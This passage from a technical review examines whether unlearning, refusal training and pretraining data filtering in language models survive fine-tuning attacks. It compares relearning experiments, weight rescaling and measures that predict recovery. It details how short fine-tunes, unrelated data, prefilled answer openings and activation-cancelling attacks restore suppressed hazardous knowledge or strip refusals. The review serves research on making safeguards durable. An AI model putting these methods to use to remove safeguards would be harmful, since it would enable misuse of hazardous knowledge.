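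To counter the attack, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the forget set's questions in many different forms before unlearning, which cut their average similarity to the attack questions from 0.45 to 0.22. The loss ratio then settled near 1, and after 50 unlearning steps the attack recovered none of the names. Forgetting also took fewer steps, which did less damage to the model, and its average score on retained authors was 0.31 instead of 0.16. However, the attack still used the original form of question, and an attacker might do better with data as varied as the new forget set.

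The evidence that form matters more than topic is strong on TOFU, where the text is unusually uniform, but weaker elsewhere. On the Harry Potter part of BLUR, the similarity scores for the high-, medium- and low-relevance datasets were 0.189, 0.177 and 0.182. These scores fit the finding that all three datasets worked about equally well, but the differences are too small to show that form was the reason.

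Some independent support comes from Hu and colleagues, who tried several kinds of attack text on their name lists. English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair every time. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" restored it 9 per cent of the time, the same as gibberish, while lists of English women's names did so 20 per cent of the time. Hu and colleagues read this as evidence that related text works better. But the Japanese text contained "Anthony" and the women's names did not, so similarity of form seems to fit the results at least as well.

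### Whether unrelated data restores knowledge

The results with filler text and gibberish both suggest that unrelated data can restore some of the forgotten material. Łucki and colleagues likewise recovered hazardous knowledge with a few unrelated examples in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024). Dang, Nguyen and colleagues report the opposite for RMU-type methods in *Beyond forgetting* (2026).

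Dang and colleagues studied variants of RMU in which the vector that displaces the model's activations represents a concept, such as truthfulness or refusal, instead of being random. The version with a random vector, which is closest to ordinary RMU, lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP biology from 63.9 to 26.8 per cent. Fine-tuning on five texts from the biology forget set raised it to 59.0 per cent. Small amounts of general biology text also restored the knowledge, but Wikipedia articles did not in tests with 5 to 1,000 samples.

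| Study | Unlearning method | Unrelated attack data | Learning rate and budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeb and Roger | RMU, gradient difference, incorrect answers | Unlearned questions from other academic subjects | Best of six rates from $10^{-7}$ to $3.2\times10^{-6}$; 6 passes over 628 questions | At least 88% of the original accuracy |
| Yoon and colleagues | Gradient ascent, NPO | Filler text | $10^{-5}$; 30 steps | About as much recovery as related text |
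| Dang and colleagues | RMU type | Wikipedia articles | $2\times10^{-4}$ with LoRA; 3 passes over 5 to 1,000 samples | No recovery |

A weak attack does not explain the failure. Dang and colleagues trained on one sample at a time, so their largest run had about 3,000 updates, a hundred times the number used with the filler text. Their learning rate was also twenty times higher, though learning rates are not directly comparable between LoRA and full fine-tuning. They also aren't directly comparable between optimizers, which affects the first row because Deeb and Roger used Lion and the others used AdamW.

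A more likely reason is that "unrelated" means something different in each row. In Deeb and Roger's MMLU experiment, the attacker's questions came from other subjects, but the model had unlearned those subjects too. Dang and colleagues saw the same effect across domains. Fine-tuning on five cybersecurity texts from the forget set raised accuracy on biology from 26.8 to 58.1 per cent. The same unlearning procedure had suppressed both topics.

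The Wikipedia articles were unrelated in a stronger sense, because Dang and colleagues had used other text from the same collection as their retain set. The unlearning had therefore trained the model to process such articles as before, and further training on them did little to push the weights in a direction that would undo the misdirection. Gradient ascent, by contrast, damages a model broadly, so training on almost any text may repair some of the damage.

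On this reading, a dataset restores knowledge to the extent that unlearning made the model worse at that dataset. This would also explain the result with Yoon and colleagues' name questions, which came from the retain set but used wording that the unlearning had suppressed. This is still a conjecture. A direct test would measure how much unlearning raises the loss on various texts and check whether the increase predicts how much knowledge fine-tuning on those texts restores. The conjecture may not explain the recovery that Łucki and colleagues found with a few unrelated examples.

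One failed fine-tune is not evidence that the knowledge was removed. When Dang and colleagues unlearned with a truthfulness vector, fine-tuning on the five biology texts recovered nothing, and accuracy fell from 29.7 to 25.3 per cent. Another attack, which cancelled the difference between the unlearned model's activations and the original model's, raised the same model's accuracy to 62.8 per cent, almost its original score.

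### What follows for immunization

Very little fine-tuning can undo a safeguard that leaves knowledge in the weights. The withheld book titles came back after 30 steps, and the biology knowledge in an RMU-type model came back after three passes over five texts. An immunized model is supposed to require much more fine-tuning than that. The attacker also does not need hazardous data, so restricting access to such data gives limited protection. Yoon and colleagues note that companies selling fine-tuning could reject requests on a sensitive topic but would struggle to recognize harmless questions that only resemble the forgotten ones in form.

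This probably applies even more strongly to refusals. Yoon and colleagues also trained models to refuse the forgotten questions, and the names were far easier to recover from these models than from the unlearned ones. Deeb and Roger applied their attack to the defence RepNoise, which is meant to turn a model's harmful representations into noise. After a wide search over learning rates and training lengths, they got the same accuracy from fine-tuning the defended model as from fine-tuning the original. They acknowledge that safety may not require removing the knowledge, since making it hard enough to reach could suffice, but none of the safeguards they tested made it that hard.

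The experiments provide much less evidence about how hard it is to teach a model something it lacks, because by design they withhold the answers from the attacker. For example, after unlearning with gradient difference, fine-tuning on some of the invented birth years did not bring back the others. This is some of the best evidence in these studies that unlearning removed anything. But the model had originally learned all of the birth years from a short fine-tune, and anyone with the list could presumably teach them again the same way.

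## Comparisons with models that never learned the material

Running the same attack on a model that never learned the material helps show whether unlearning removed knowledge or only hid it, but making such a control can take a lot of compute. A short fine-tune is enough for TOFU's invented authors, whereas a control for knowledge learned in pretraining requires pretraining a second model. Researchers have either used small image classifiers, which take a few hours to retrain, or done the extra pretraining.

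Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, turned the comparison into a criterion for tamper-resistant unlearning. Let $M_U$ be the unlearned model, $M_R$ the retrained reference model, and $A$ an attack that fine-tunes on the retain set plus a few examples from the forget set. With $\mathrm{Acc}$ for accuracy on the forget-set examples that the attacker did not use, the criterion is

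$$\mathrm{Acc}(A(M_U))\le\mathrm{Acc}(A(M_R)).$$

The attacker may also use no forget-set examples at all, which was enough to break several methods.

### Image classifiers that relearn from the retain set

Siddiqui and colleagues chose image classifiers because forgetting has a clear meaning for them. If the model must forget 500 labelled photographs, the reference model is the same network trained on the other 49,500. With hazardous biology, nobody can draw an exact line between forbidden and permitted knowledge, or find every document from which a model learned a given fact.

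Siddiqui and colleagues mainly used ResNet-18, a standard classifier with about 11 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. The forget set was 500 photographs of aeroplanes, a tenth of that class. A classifier can recognize a typical aeroplane even if it never trained on that picture, so the reference model already scored almost perfectly on typical photographs and there was nothing to relearn. Randomly chosen photographs gave nearly the same result, because most photographs are typical. The researchers therefore used the least typical aeroplanes. The reference model labelled just under half of these correctly.

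Several unlearning methods lowered accuracy on these images to about 50 per cent, close to the reference model. These methods included SCRUB, random relabelling (which trains on the forget set with random labels) and circuit breaking (which pushes a network's activations on forgotten data away from their original values). Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned each network on the retain set alone. Accuracy on the forgotten aeroplanes rose to nearly 100 per cent in the unlearned networks but stayed at about 50 per cent in the reference model. The attack used no forgotten images, so the difference must come from something that unlearning left in the weights.

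The result held when the 500 atypical images came from all ten classes, and on CIFAR-100. The gap was smaller on a set of larger photographs, where SCRUB's accuracy on the forget set rose from 85.7 to 93.4 per cent during the attack, while the reference model's fell from 67.5 to 63.5 per cent.

The attack worked slightly less well when new photographs replaced the retain set. Retraining on the images the network originally saw alongside the forgotten ones seems to help restore the forgotten ones. The choice of training data may matter less for language models, since twenty paragraphs of filler text restored Harry Potter answers about as well as related passages did.

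Siddiqui and colleagues ran a simple membership test, which uses a network's loss on an image to guess whether the image was in its training data. The test was right 51.6 per cent of the time for SCRUB and 52.2 per cent for the reference model, while random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. SCRUB therefore matched the reference model on two more ordinary tests, forget-set accuracy and membership, but still failed after further training.

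### Distance from the original weights

To explain why some methods resisted better, Siddiqui and colleagues compared each unlearned network with the original in two ways. The first was the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights, $\lVert w_U-w_P\rVert_2$, where $w_P$ are the original weights and $w_U$ the weights after unlearning. The second, linear mode connectivity, concerns the networks that lie between them,

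$$w(\lambda)=(1-\lambda)\,w_P+\lambda\,w_U,\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1.$$

The two networks are linearly connected if accuracy stays high along this whole line. If accuracy collapses partway, a barrier of high loss separates them.

A barrier separated the original network from the retrained reference model, even though both had started from the same random weights. SCRUB's network had no barrier and lay very close to the original, so a short fine-tune could easily move it back. Circuit breaking and random relabelling had also moved the weights very little. Methods that shrink the weights while fine-tuning on the retain set moved them further and resisted relearning better. Distance from the original predicted resistance more reliably than the barrier did.

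Siddiqui and colleagues then built defences that deliberately move the weights. Weight distortion adds random noise to every weight and repairs the damage by training on the retain set. A second method, Weight Dist Reg, directly rewards distance from the original weights while keeping the loss on the retain set low. A third creates a barrier between the two networks by raising the loss at the midpoint of the line between them. The third method was the weakest of these defences on CIFAR-10. It created a barrier but left the weights fairly close to their original values.

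Some of their figures for CIFAR-10 show how much the amount of unlearning mattered:

| Method | Passes of unlearning | Forget-set accuracy before the attack | After fine-tuning on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with shrinking weights | 10 | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| Fine-tuning with shrinking weights | 100 | 41.8% | 66.1% |
| Weight distortion | 1 | 43.5% | 61.1% |
| Weight distortion | 100 | 45.8% | 58.6% |

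Even weight distortion ended somewhat above the reference model, so a little of the material probably remained. A hundred passes of unlearning took about two and a half hours, while training the original network took three, so unlearning for that long saves little time over retraining, and the result after a single pass is more useful. But the most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images, and Weight Dist Reg stopped working on a network about twice as large, where Siddiqui and colleagues had reused its settings without tuning them.

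How far this applies to language models is unclear. Weight distortion partially retrains the network. Noise destroys some of what the network learned, and training on the retain set restores the part worth keeping. This takes little compute when the retain set is 49,500 small pictures. For a language model, the retain set is nearly the whole pretraining corpus, and restoring that knowledge might take a good part of the compute used for pretraining. Distillation after unlearning, which trains a fresh network on the unlearned model's outputs, takes a similar amount of compute.

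### Language models pretrained on filtered data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text on hazardous biology. The models had the same design, with 6.9 billion parameters, and each trained on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens were an annealing stage with more specialist and instructional text.

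The filter worked in two stages. A language model drew up a list of key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. Training documents with at least two of these terms went on to the second stage, and the rest, more than 90 per cent, stayed in the data without further checks. A small text classifier, trained partly on documents labelled by experts, then decided whether each document in the second stage was really about the hazardous subject. The classifier used less than one per cent as much computation as training the model.

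The strong filter removed every document that the word list caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9.4 per cent of the annealing documents. The weak filter did the same in pretraining but used the classifier in the annealing stage, so it removed only 5.0 per cent there. Some of the remaining text was repeated in the filtered models' training to keep the amount of training equal.

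A model can get 46 per cent of WMDP's biology questions right by always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore kept only the 868 questions that three other language models could not answer from the options alone. They also added a version of the test in which the model scores each answer separately without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. On general tests of knowledge and reasoning, O'Brien and colleagues found no loss from filtering.

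For comparison, they applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, in one case with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations to bring out unwanted behaviour and then trains the model to avoid it. Before any fine-tuning, these safeguards worked about as well as filtering, and slightly better on the multiple-choice questions.

The filtered models substantially resisted fine-tuning throughout an attack of up to 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred. The attack made two passes through WMDP's biology forget set, or about 305 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over circuit breaking.

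A second attack trained the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological weapons. It quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores at all. The image classifiers showed the same pattern, in which harmless training brought back knowledge that a method had suppressed but did nothing for a model that had never acquired it. Studies disagree about whether unrelated data can restore knowledge. This evidently depends on the unlearning method, since Wikipedia articles had failed to restore hazardous knowledge in the RMU-type models of Dang and colleagues.

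The filtered models are only an approximate reference. The word list removed much harmless text along with its target, and no filter catches everything. The comparison may also make filtering look more effective than it is, because the filter's terms and the attack's text came from the same forget set. The attack therefore doesn't test generalization in Rosati and colleagues' sense.

### What filtering leaves open

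A model can use information it never learned if that information is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, so filtering and circuit breaking complement each other, but fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt defeated every defence they tried. They remark that an attacker who can search for the right paper may not gain much from the model anyway.

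Filtering also seems to work better against some kinds of harm than others. Other researchers had filtered toxic text out of pretraining data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues attacked such models by fine-tuning and found that they were not consistently harder to break than unfiltered ones. They suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness, or a willingness to help with anything, does not depend on precise knowledge. If they are right, filtering does little against attackers who only want to change what a model is willing to do.

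Adding false information did not help. O'Brien and colleagues rewrote the hazardous documents to include errors and mixed them into the annealing stage, expecting this to make the model harder to correct, but the model often scored higher on the hazardous questions. They suspect that it learned from the biology-like text to exploit regularities in the test.

O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that 10,000 steps is a lot. Someone who can run a hundred steps has the hardware and code to run several thousand more for very little money. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) estimates that one of their full attacks takes about 50 dollars of rented computing, provided the attacker already has the data. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the main obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than 200,000 dollars to make, and dangerous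 material would be harder to collect than these proxies. But nobody knows how good an attacker's data has to be.

They also caution that the models were all one size, had no instruction training and were weaker than other open models of that size. They add that the tests measure factual knowledge rather than the ability to do harm, and that a better attack might have succeeded where one failed.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

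Filters depend on labels, and good labels are expensive. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98 per cent of hazardous documents, but more than half of what it flags is harmless. A developer has to accept either missing some hazardous documents or losing useful ones.

Shilov and colleagues let the model train on everything but steer the hazardous knowledge into weights that they can delete afterwards. They divide the weights $\theta$ in each layer into a small part $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ and a large part $\theta_{\text{retain}}$. When a training example carries the hazardous label, they compute the gradient as usual and then set part of it to zero,

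$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\;\longrightarrow\;\big(\nabla_{\theta_{\text{forget}}}\mathcal{L},\;0\big),$$

so the example changes only the small part. When an example carries a safe label, the model has to process it with $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ switched off, which teaches the large part to manage alone. Uncertain examples train the whole network normally. At the end, Shilov and colleagues set $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ to zero.

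This method tolerates missed labels better than filtering does. Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove, and hid the labels of some of the Spanish stories. With filtering, the model learned a good deal of Spanish from even a few missed stories. With the divided weights, the unlabelled stories still mostly changed $\theta_{\text{forget}}$, apparently because those weights already handled Spanish, so deleting them removed most of what the model had learned from those stories. The leakage into other weights shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights, though all of these models are tiny by current standards.

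They then trained a model of 254 million weights on the English Wikipedia, with biology as the target. The method slowed learning of everything else by about 6 per cent. To test tamper resistance, they fine-tuned on biology text until the loss on biology reached its baseline level, and compared four ways of removing the subject:

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after pretraining | 13 million |
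| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million |
| Divided weights | 92 million |

The models in the last two rows took equally long to teach, although one had never read an article labelled as biology or a neighbouring subject and the other had trained on all of them and then had the weights that held the knowledge removed. Having once seen the material therefore does not by itself make relearning quick. Relearning speed seems to depend on whether the knowledge is still in the released weights. That is encouraging for unlearning in principle, but this method has to be in place before pretraining begins, so it cannot be applied to a finished model.

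The advantage over RMU is a factor of seven, which is smaller than the advantage over circuit breaking that O'Brien and colleagues report. The two factors are not really comparable, because the experiments differ in model size, attack and what they measure.

### Rescaling the filtered model

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the speed of fine-tuning is poor evidence of what information a model contains. Rescaling a network's weights, as SpecDef does, can change how fast it learns without changing its outputs.

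A model with two weights shows how. Suppose its output is $abx$ for an input $x$, so that only the product $ab$ matters. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the product and $\eta$ the learning rate, one step of gradient descent changes the product by approximately

$$\Delta(ab)\approx-\eta\,(a^2+b^2)\,g.$$

With $a=b=1$ the bracket is 2. With $a=4$ and $b=\tfrac14$ the model computes the same output, but the bracket is about 16, so one step moves the product about eight times as far. If the imbalance between $a$ and $b$ is much larger, the step overshoots and training becomes slow or unstable.

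The attention layers of a language model contain such products. Rosati and colleagues rescaled them in two of the *Deep Ignorance* models, the strongly filtered one and the unfiltered one. Rescaling requires no data or training and doesn't change the models' outputs. They then fine-tuned every version on 1,173 of WMDP's biology questions and tested it on another 100. They repeated each 293-update run three times with the questions in a different order.

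| Model | Final accuracy on training questions | Final accuracy on held-out questions | Median updates to 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slower | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

After rescaling, the filtered model learned the training questions as well as the unfiltered one did. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction made it learn more slowly than the filtered one, even though it had lost no knowledge. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the tamper resistance found in *Deep Ignorance* is an artefact of how the weights are scaled.

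The slowed unfiltered model confirms that slow recovery does not prove that knowledge is gone. The experiment gives weaker support to the claim about *Deep Ignorance*. The 69.3 per cent score comes from questions whose answers the attack trains on, so it is little evidence about prior knowledge. On held-out questions, the rescaled filtered model scored 54.0 per cent and the unfiltered one 60.0 per cent. That difference is six questions out of a hundred, too few to establish whether the models really differ.

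The attack also differs from the original one. O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific text for up to 10,000 steps and left out questions that a model could guess from the options. Rosati and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions for 293 steps and included the guessable ones. Some of the improvement may therefore be skill at taking the test, and the filtered model's 45.3 per cent is about what a model would score by picking the longest answer. Rosati and colleagues measured accuracy every 25 updates, and the unscaled filtered model was only one measurement behind the unfiltered model. Because filtering makes so little difference under this attack, the attack is a poor test of whether rescaling removes that difference.

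Rosati and colleagues sped up learning in the filtered model and slowed it in the unfiltered one, but did not try to speed it up in the unfiltered one. An attacker will choose the scaling that makes each model learn fastest. If the unfiltered model sped up as well, filtering would still have an advantage. The most useful next experiment would repeat the original attack on scientific text, using the fastest-learning version of each model.

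Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs and this budget, and say that filtering can still be useful. Their main claim is the mathematical one that the absence of information at release cannot on its own guarantee a slow attack. O'Brien and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply yet.

### Teaching a model that has nothing to recover

The retrained reference model is the standard for unlearning, but it can also learn from part of the missing material, to an extent that depends on the material. When Siddiqui and colleagues added some of the forgotten aeroplanes to the attack data, the reference model's accuracy on the rest of them rose slightly. It did not rise when the forgotten images were atypical ones from every class, presumably because those images have too little in common for training on some to help with the others.

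A model that never learned the material can learn nearly all of it when fine-tuned on the full set. A study of protein language models, which train on sequences of amino acids instead of words, filtered viral proteins out of the pretraining data and then fine-tuned the models on the excluded families. Fine-tuning recovered almost all of the lost performance, though larger models needed more computation. These models had met the standard of unlearning by construction, since they had never trained on the viral proteins, but anyone with the excluded sequences could still train the models on them.

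A reference model can be easier to teach than an unlearned one. Rosati and colleagues trained a very small language model to sort news articles by subject, then scrubbed its ability to recognize two of the subjects. The scrubbed model needed about 252 updates to regain the ability. The same pretrained model without any news training needed about 75, and a randomly initialized one had not succeeded after 1,000. The comparison is rough, because the pretrained model without news training was also much worse at the subjects the scrubbed model had kept. But it suggests that general knowledge from pretraining was enough for quick learning, and that scrubbing had made the model harder to teach than one that had never learned the task. Speed depended on scaling for the scrubbed model too, and in one run rescaling cut recovery from 280 updates to 25.

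A model can meet the standard for unlearning without meeting the standard for immunization. If it exactly matches a model retrained without the material, it resists harmful fine-tuning only to the extent that the missing knowledge is hard to learn and the training data is hard to find.

A developer who wants more than this has to make the model harder to teach than one that never learned the material. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried this during pretraining in *DETER*. They trained on a filtered corpus and periodically used gradient ascent to push the model away from the unwanted subject, which was medicine in their tests. With a one-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed more than twenty times as many tokens of medical text as with filtering alone to reach an unfiltered model's loss on such text. The resulting model does not qualify as exact unlearning, but it is an improvement as immunization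 if the slowdown persists when an attacker rescales the weights before fine-tuning.

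## Measurements of what unlearning and safety training change inside a model

Short fine-tunes undo both unlearning and refusals, but possibly for different reasons. To investigate these reasons, researchers have measured how training changes a model's output probabilities, activations and weights. A measurement is most useful if it predicts, before an attack, how much the attack will recover. One that only changes along with the test score is weaker evidence, because the learning rate may affect both.

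### A thin change over intact abilities

The idea that fine-tuning leaves earlier abilities in place predates most work on relearning. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers whose abilities they knew exactly. They built some from hand-written programs and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar, with tasks such as counting a particular letter. Fine-tuning could make a model appear to lose its original ability, but removing a few neurons often brought the ability back, and a simple classifier could still read the original answer from the activations. Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over existing abilities, which further fine-tuning quickly removes. These tasks are very different from refusing harmful requests, so the conclusion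 was only a hypothesis about safety training.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) made such a measurement in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They took Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, each in a base version and a safety-trained chat version, and compared the two versions' predictions at every position $t$ of a harmful answer $y$ to a question $x$:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big).$$

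The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so safety training had mainly changed how an answer begins. Two further tests support this. A base model without safety training gave far fewer harmful answers when Qi, Panda and colleagues started its answer with a phrase such as "I cannot". The chat models often continued a harmful answer when the researchers supplied its first few words.

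They also tracked a fine-tuning attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 100 harmful examples. The gradients were largest at the first few tokens, and the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent in six updates. These measurements show only that the probabilities of the early tokens change as the refusals disappear. But fine-tuning removed much less of the safety training when a modified loss held those probabilities close to their original values, which suggests that the change is part of the cause. The modified loss doesn't protect open-weight models, because an attacker can choose an ordinary one.

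### Drift in a model's activations

Studies of unlearning have mostly looked at activations and weights instead. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, measured how far unlearning moves a model's activations and whether that distance predicts recovery. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of activations varies most. For each layer $i$, they averaged the activations on a set of texts and recorded the average's position $p_i$ along the original model's two leading directions. Their summary measure, here called drift, is the average movement over all $L$ layers:

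$$d=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\big\lVert p_i^{\text{unlearned}}-p_i^{\text{original}}\big\rVert_2 .$$

In the main experiment, Xu and colleagues trained Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights, to forget scientific abstracts and computer code in 100 successive requests. They used gradient ascent at three learning rates and then fine-tuned each resulting model on the forget set. The original model's accuracy on that set was 78.9 per cent.

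| Learning rate of unlearning | Forget-set accuracy after unlearning | Drift on the forget set | Forget-set accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3\times10^{-6}$ | 16.8% | 9.6 | 80.8% |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 9.1% | 11.5 | 80.0% |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | about 0% | 133.2 | 2.1% |

Accuracy after unlearning was very low in all three models and could hardly be used to predict that two of them would recover and one would not. Drift did predict this, but the learning rate would have predicted the same outcome, so this experiment does not establish that measuring drift improves the prediction. The model that failed to recover had also lost all its accuracy on the retain set and regained only 1.8 per cent. It was too damaged to relearn even the text that Xu and colleagues were training it on.

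There is no common threshold of drift beyond which recovery fails. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent produced a drift of 2.56, and relearning brought accuracy back to 77.2 per cent. NPO produced a smaller drift of 1.26, but accuracy after relearning was only 43.6 per cent. A developer could use drift to compare different strengths of one method on one model, but not to certify an unlearned model.

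Xu and colleagues also varied the data used for relearning. They started from another Yi-6B model unlearned with gradient ascent, with a forget-set accuracy of zero and a drift of 31.7. The amounts below are percentages of the forget set's size.

| Amount of relearning data | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
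| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Unrelated text worked, but only in much larger amounts. This fits the conjecture that data restores knowledge to the extent that unlearning made the model worse at that data, since gradient ascent without a retain term had made the model worse at nearly everything. However, Xu and colleagues had no retrained reference model. A model that had never seen these abstracts could presumably still predict much of their text, so some of the recovery may be general competence in English and programming.

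Other ways of recovering knowledge did not work on the same kind of model. Rewording the questions, adding a jailbreak prompt, supplying five examples from the forget set and compressing the weights to four bits each left accuracy at or below 0.03 per cent, whereas fine-tuning restored it to 78.2 per cent. Refusals, by contrast, can be bypassed by supplying a few words. This difference may reflect how badly the model was damaged more than how unlearning generally works.

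Developers want forgetting that fine-tuning cannot reverse and that leaves other abilities intact. Xu and colleagues found only one apparent case, using a method that restricts gradient ascent to the most influential weights. Forget-set accuracy fell to 27.8 per cent and rose only to 31.5 per cent after fine-tuning on unrelated text. But retain-set accuracy had also fallen, from 65.5 to 51.4 per cent, and the fine-tuning text included none of the forget set. In their main experiments, a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

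### Dominant and minor directions

A single number for drift does not say which part of the change an attack reverses. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, measured the change along each principal component separately, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Let $v_k$ be the $k$-th component of the original model's activations on the forget set, and let $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ be the activations of the original, unlearned and relearned models. The recovery ratio is the share of the change along $v_k$ that relearning reverses:

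$$\text{Recovery}_k=\frac{\langle h_u-h_r,\,v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u-h_o,\,v_k\rangle}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that relearning undid the change completely, and 0 means that it undid none of it.

The first few components accounted for most of the variation in the activations, and unlearning changed the model mostly along these directions. Relearning often reversed more than 90 per cent of that change. It reversed much less of the change along the minor directions, though unlearning had changed the model little along those.

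Xiao and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which activations respond linearly to small changes in the weights. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along $v_k$, then after $T$ steps of relearning

$$\text{Recovery}_k\approx 1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T),$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. Suppose an attack is long enough to reverse 95 per cent of the change along one direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it would reverse only about 3 per cent. Dominant directions carry features that many texts share, so almost every training example pushes the activations back along them. The derivation assumes that the attack data has the same dominant directions as the forget set. It is therefore a better account of attacks with related text than of attacks with unrelated text.

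Xiao and colleagues tested whether the dominant directions matter causally by removing them from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, which pushed the unlearning into the remaining directions. As controls, they instead removed the same number of middle-ranked or random directions. Like Deeb and Roger, they attacked the model by training it on four fifths of the facts and testing it on the rest. Before unlearning, the model scored 57.6 per cent on the cybersecurity questions and 64.0 per cent on the biology questions.

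| Directions removed from the unlearning loss | Cybersecurity, before attack | Cybersecurity, after attack | Biology, before attack | Biology, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| Middle-ranked | 19.6% | 36.9% | 22.5% | 29.3% |
| Random | 19.9% | 37.6% | 21.6% | 29.7% |

Removing the dominant directions gave the lowest scores after the attack on both subjects, so the choice of directions does affect recovery. The effect is smaller than it appears from the paper's headline measure, the rise in score during the attack. The controls look worse on that measure partly because they started below 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. Final scores after removing the dominant directions were six percentage points lower than after removing random directions on cybersecurity, and about three points lower on biology.

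Most of the resistance came from another component, a filter called CIR that removes common directions from the gradient before each update. All the models in the table used it. CIR alone lowered the cybersecurity score after the attack from 55.8 to 37.2 per cent, while removing the dominant directions from the loss without CIR lowered it only to 52.0 per cent. CIR also works against dominant directions, so its success is consistent with the explanation. One biology result is harder to reconcile with it, because removing just two directions from the loss raised the score after the attack from 29.7 to 36.7 per cent.

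### Which weights move

Siddiqui and colleagues found that image classifiers resisted relearning better when unlearning moved their weights further. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distance Is Not Enough* that in language models it matters more which weights move. To illustrate the problem with relying on distance, they added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The noise moved the weights almost as far as their own unlearning method did, yet the model still answered 56.2 per cent of WMDP's cybersecurity questions correctly, compared with 58.3 per cent originally. Fine-tuning did not raise the model's score, but only because it had forgotten almost nothing.

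Their alternative relies on the fact that a weight's gradient is proportional to the input the weight receives. If that input is close to zero on the attacker's data, training on that data hardly moves the weight. Changes to weights whose inputs are large on the forget set but close to zero on the retain set should therefore survive fine-tuning on the retain set.

Let $W_{ij}$ be the original weight from input $j$ to output $i$, and let $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ be the average sizes of that input on the forget and retain sets. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, Chen and colleagues define

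$$F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r},\qquad R_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f},\qquad D_{ij}=(\Delta W_{ij})^2,$$

where $\Delta W_{ij}$ is the change made by unlearning. $F$ is high for weights that matter more to the forget set, and $R$ for weights that matter more to the retain set. The predictor, called the forget–retain alignment gap, is

$$\cos(F,D)-\cos(R,D).$$

This measure is high when unlearning has mostly changed weights that matter to the forget set and largely left alone those that matter to the retain set. Computing it takes less than half a minute for a one-billion-parameter model and doesn't require running an attack.

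Chen and colleagues tested the gap on 30 unlearned versions of Llama-3.2, in two sizes, trained on TOFU. They report a Spearman correlation of −0.78 between the gap and recovery, compared with −0.36 for distance. Spearman correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 if they are identical to −1 if one reverses the other. Six of the 30 models came from a pruning method that sets weights to zero on much the same principle as the predictor. Without them, the reported correlations are −0.74 for the gap and −0.10 for distance.

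The scores that Chen and colleagues list for individual models do not support a correlation this strong. When their own method is excluded, the listed gaps correlate with recovery at about −0.3 in each model size, but they report −0.85 for the smaller size and −0.71 for the larger. Rounding is too small to explain the difference, and the listed distances reproduce the reported correlations for distance. They may have calculated the gap differently for the correlations. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the evidence that the gap predicts recovery is weak.

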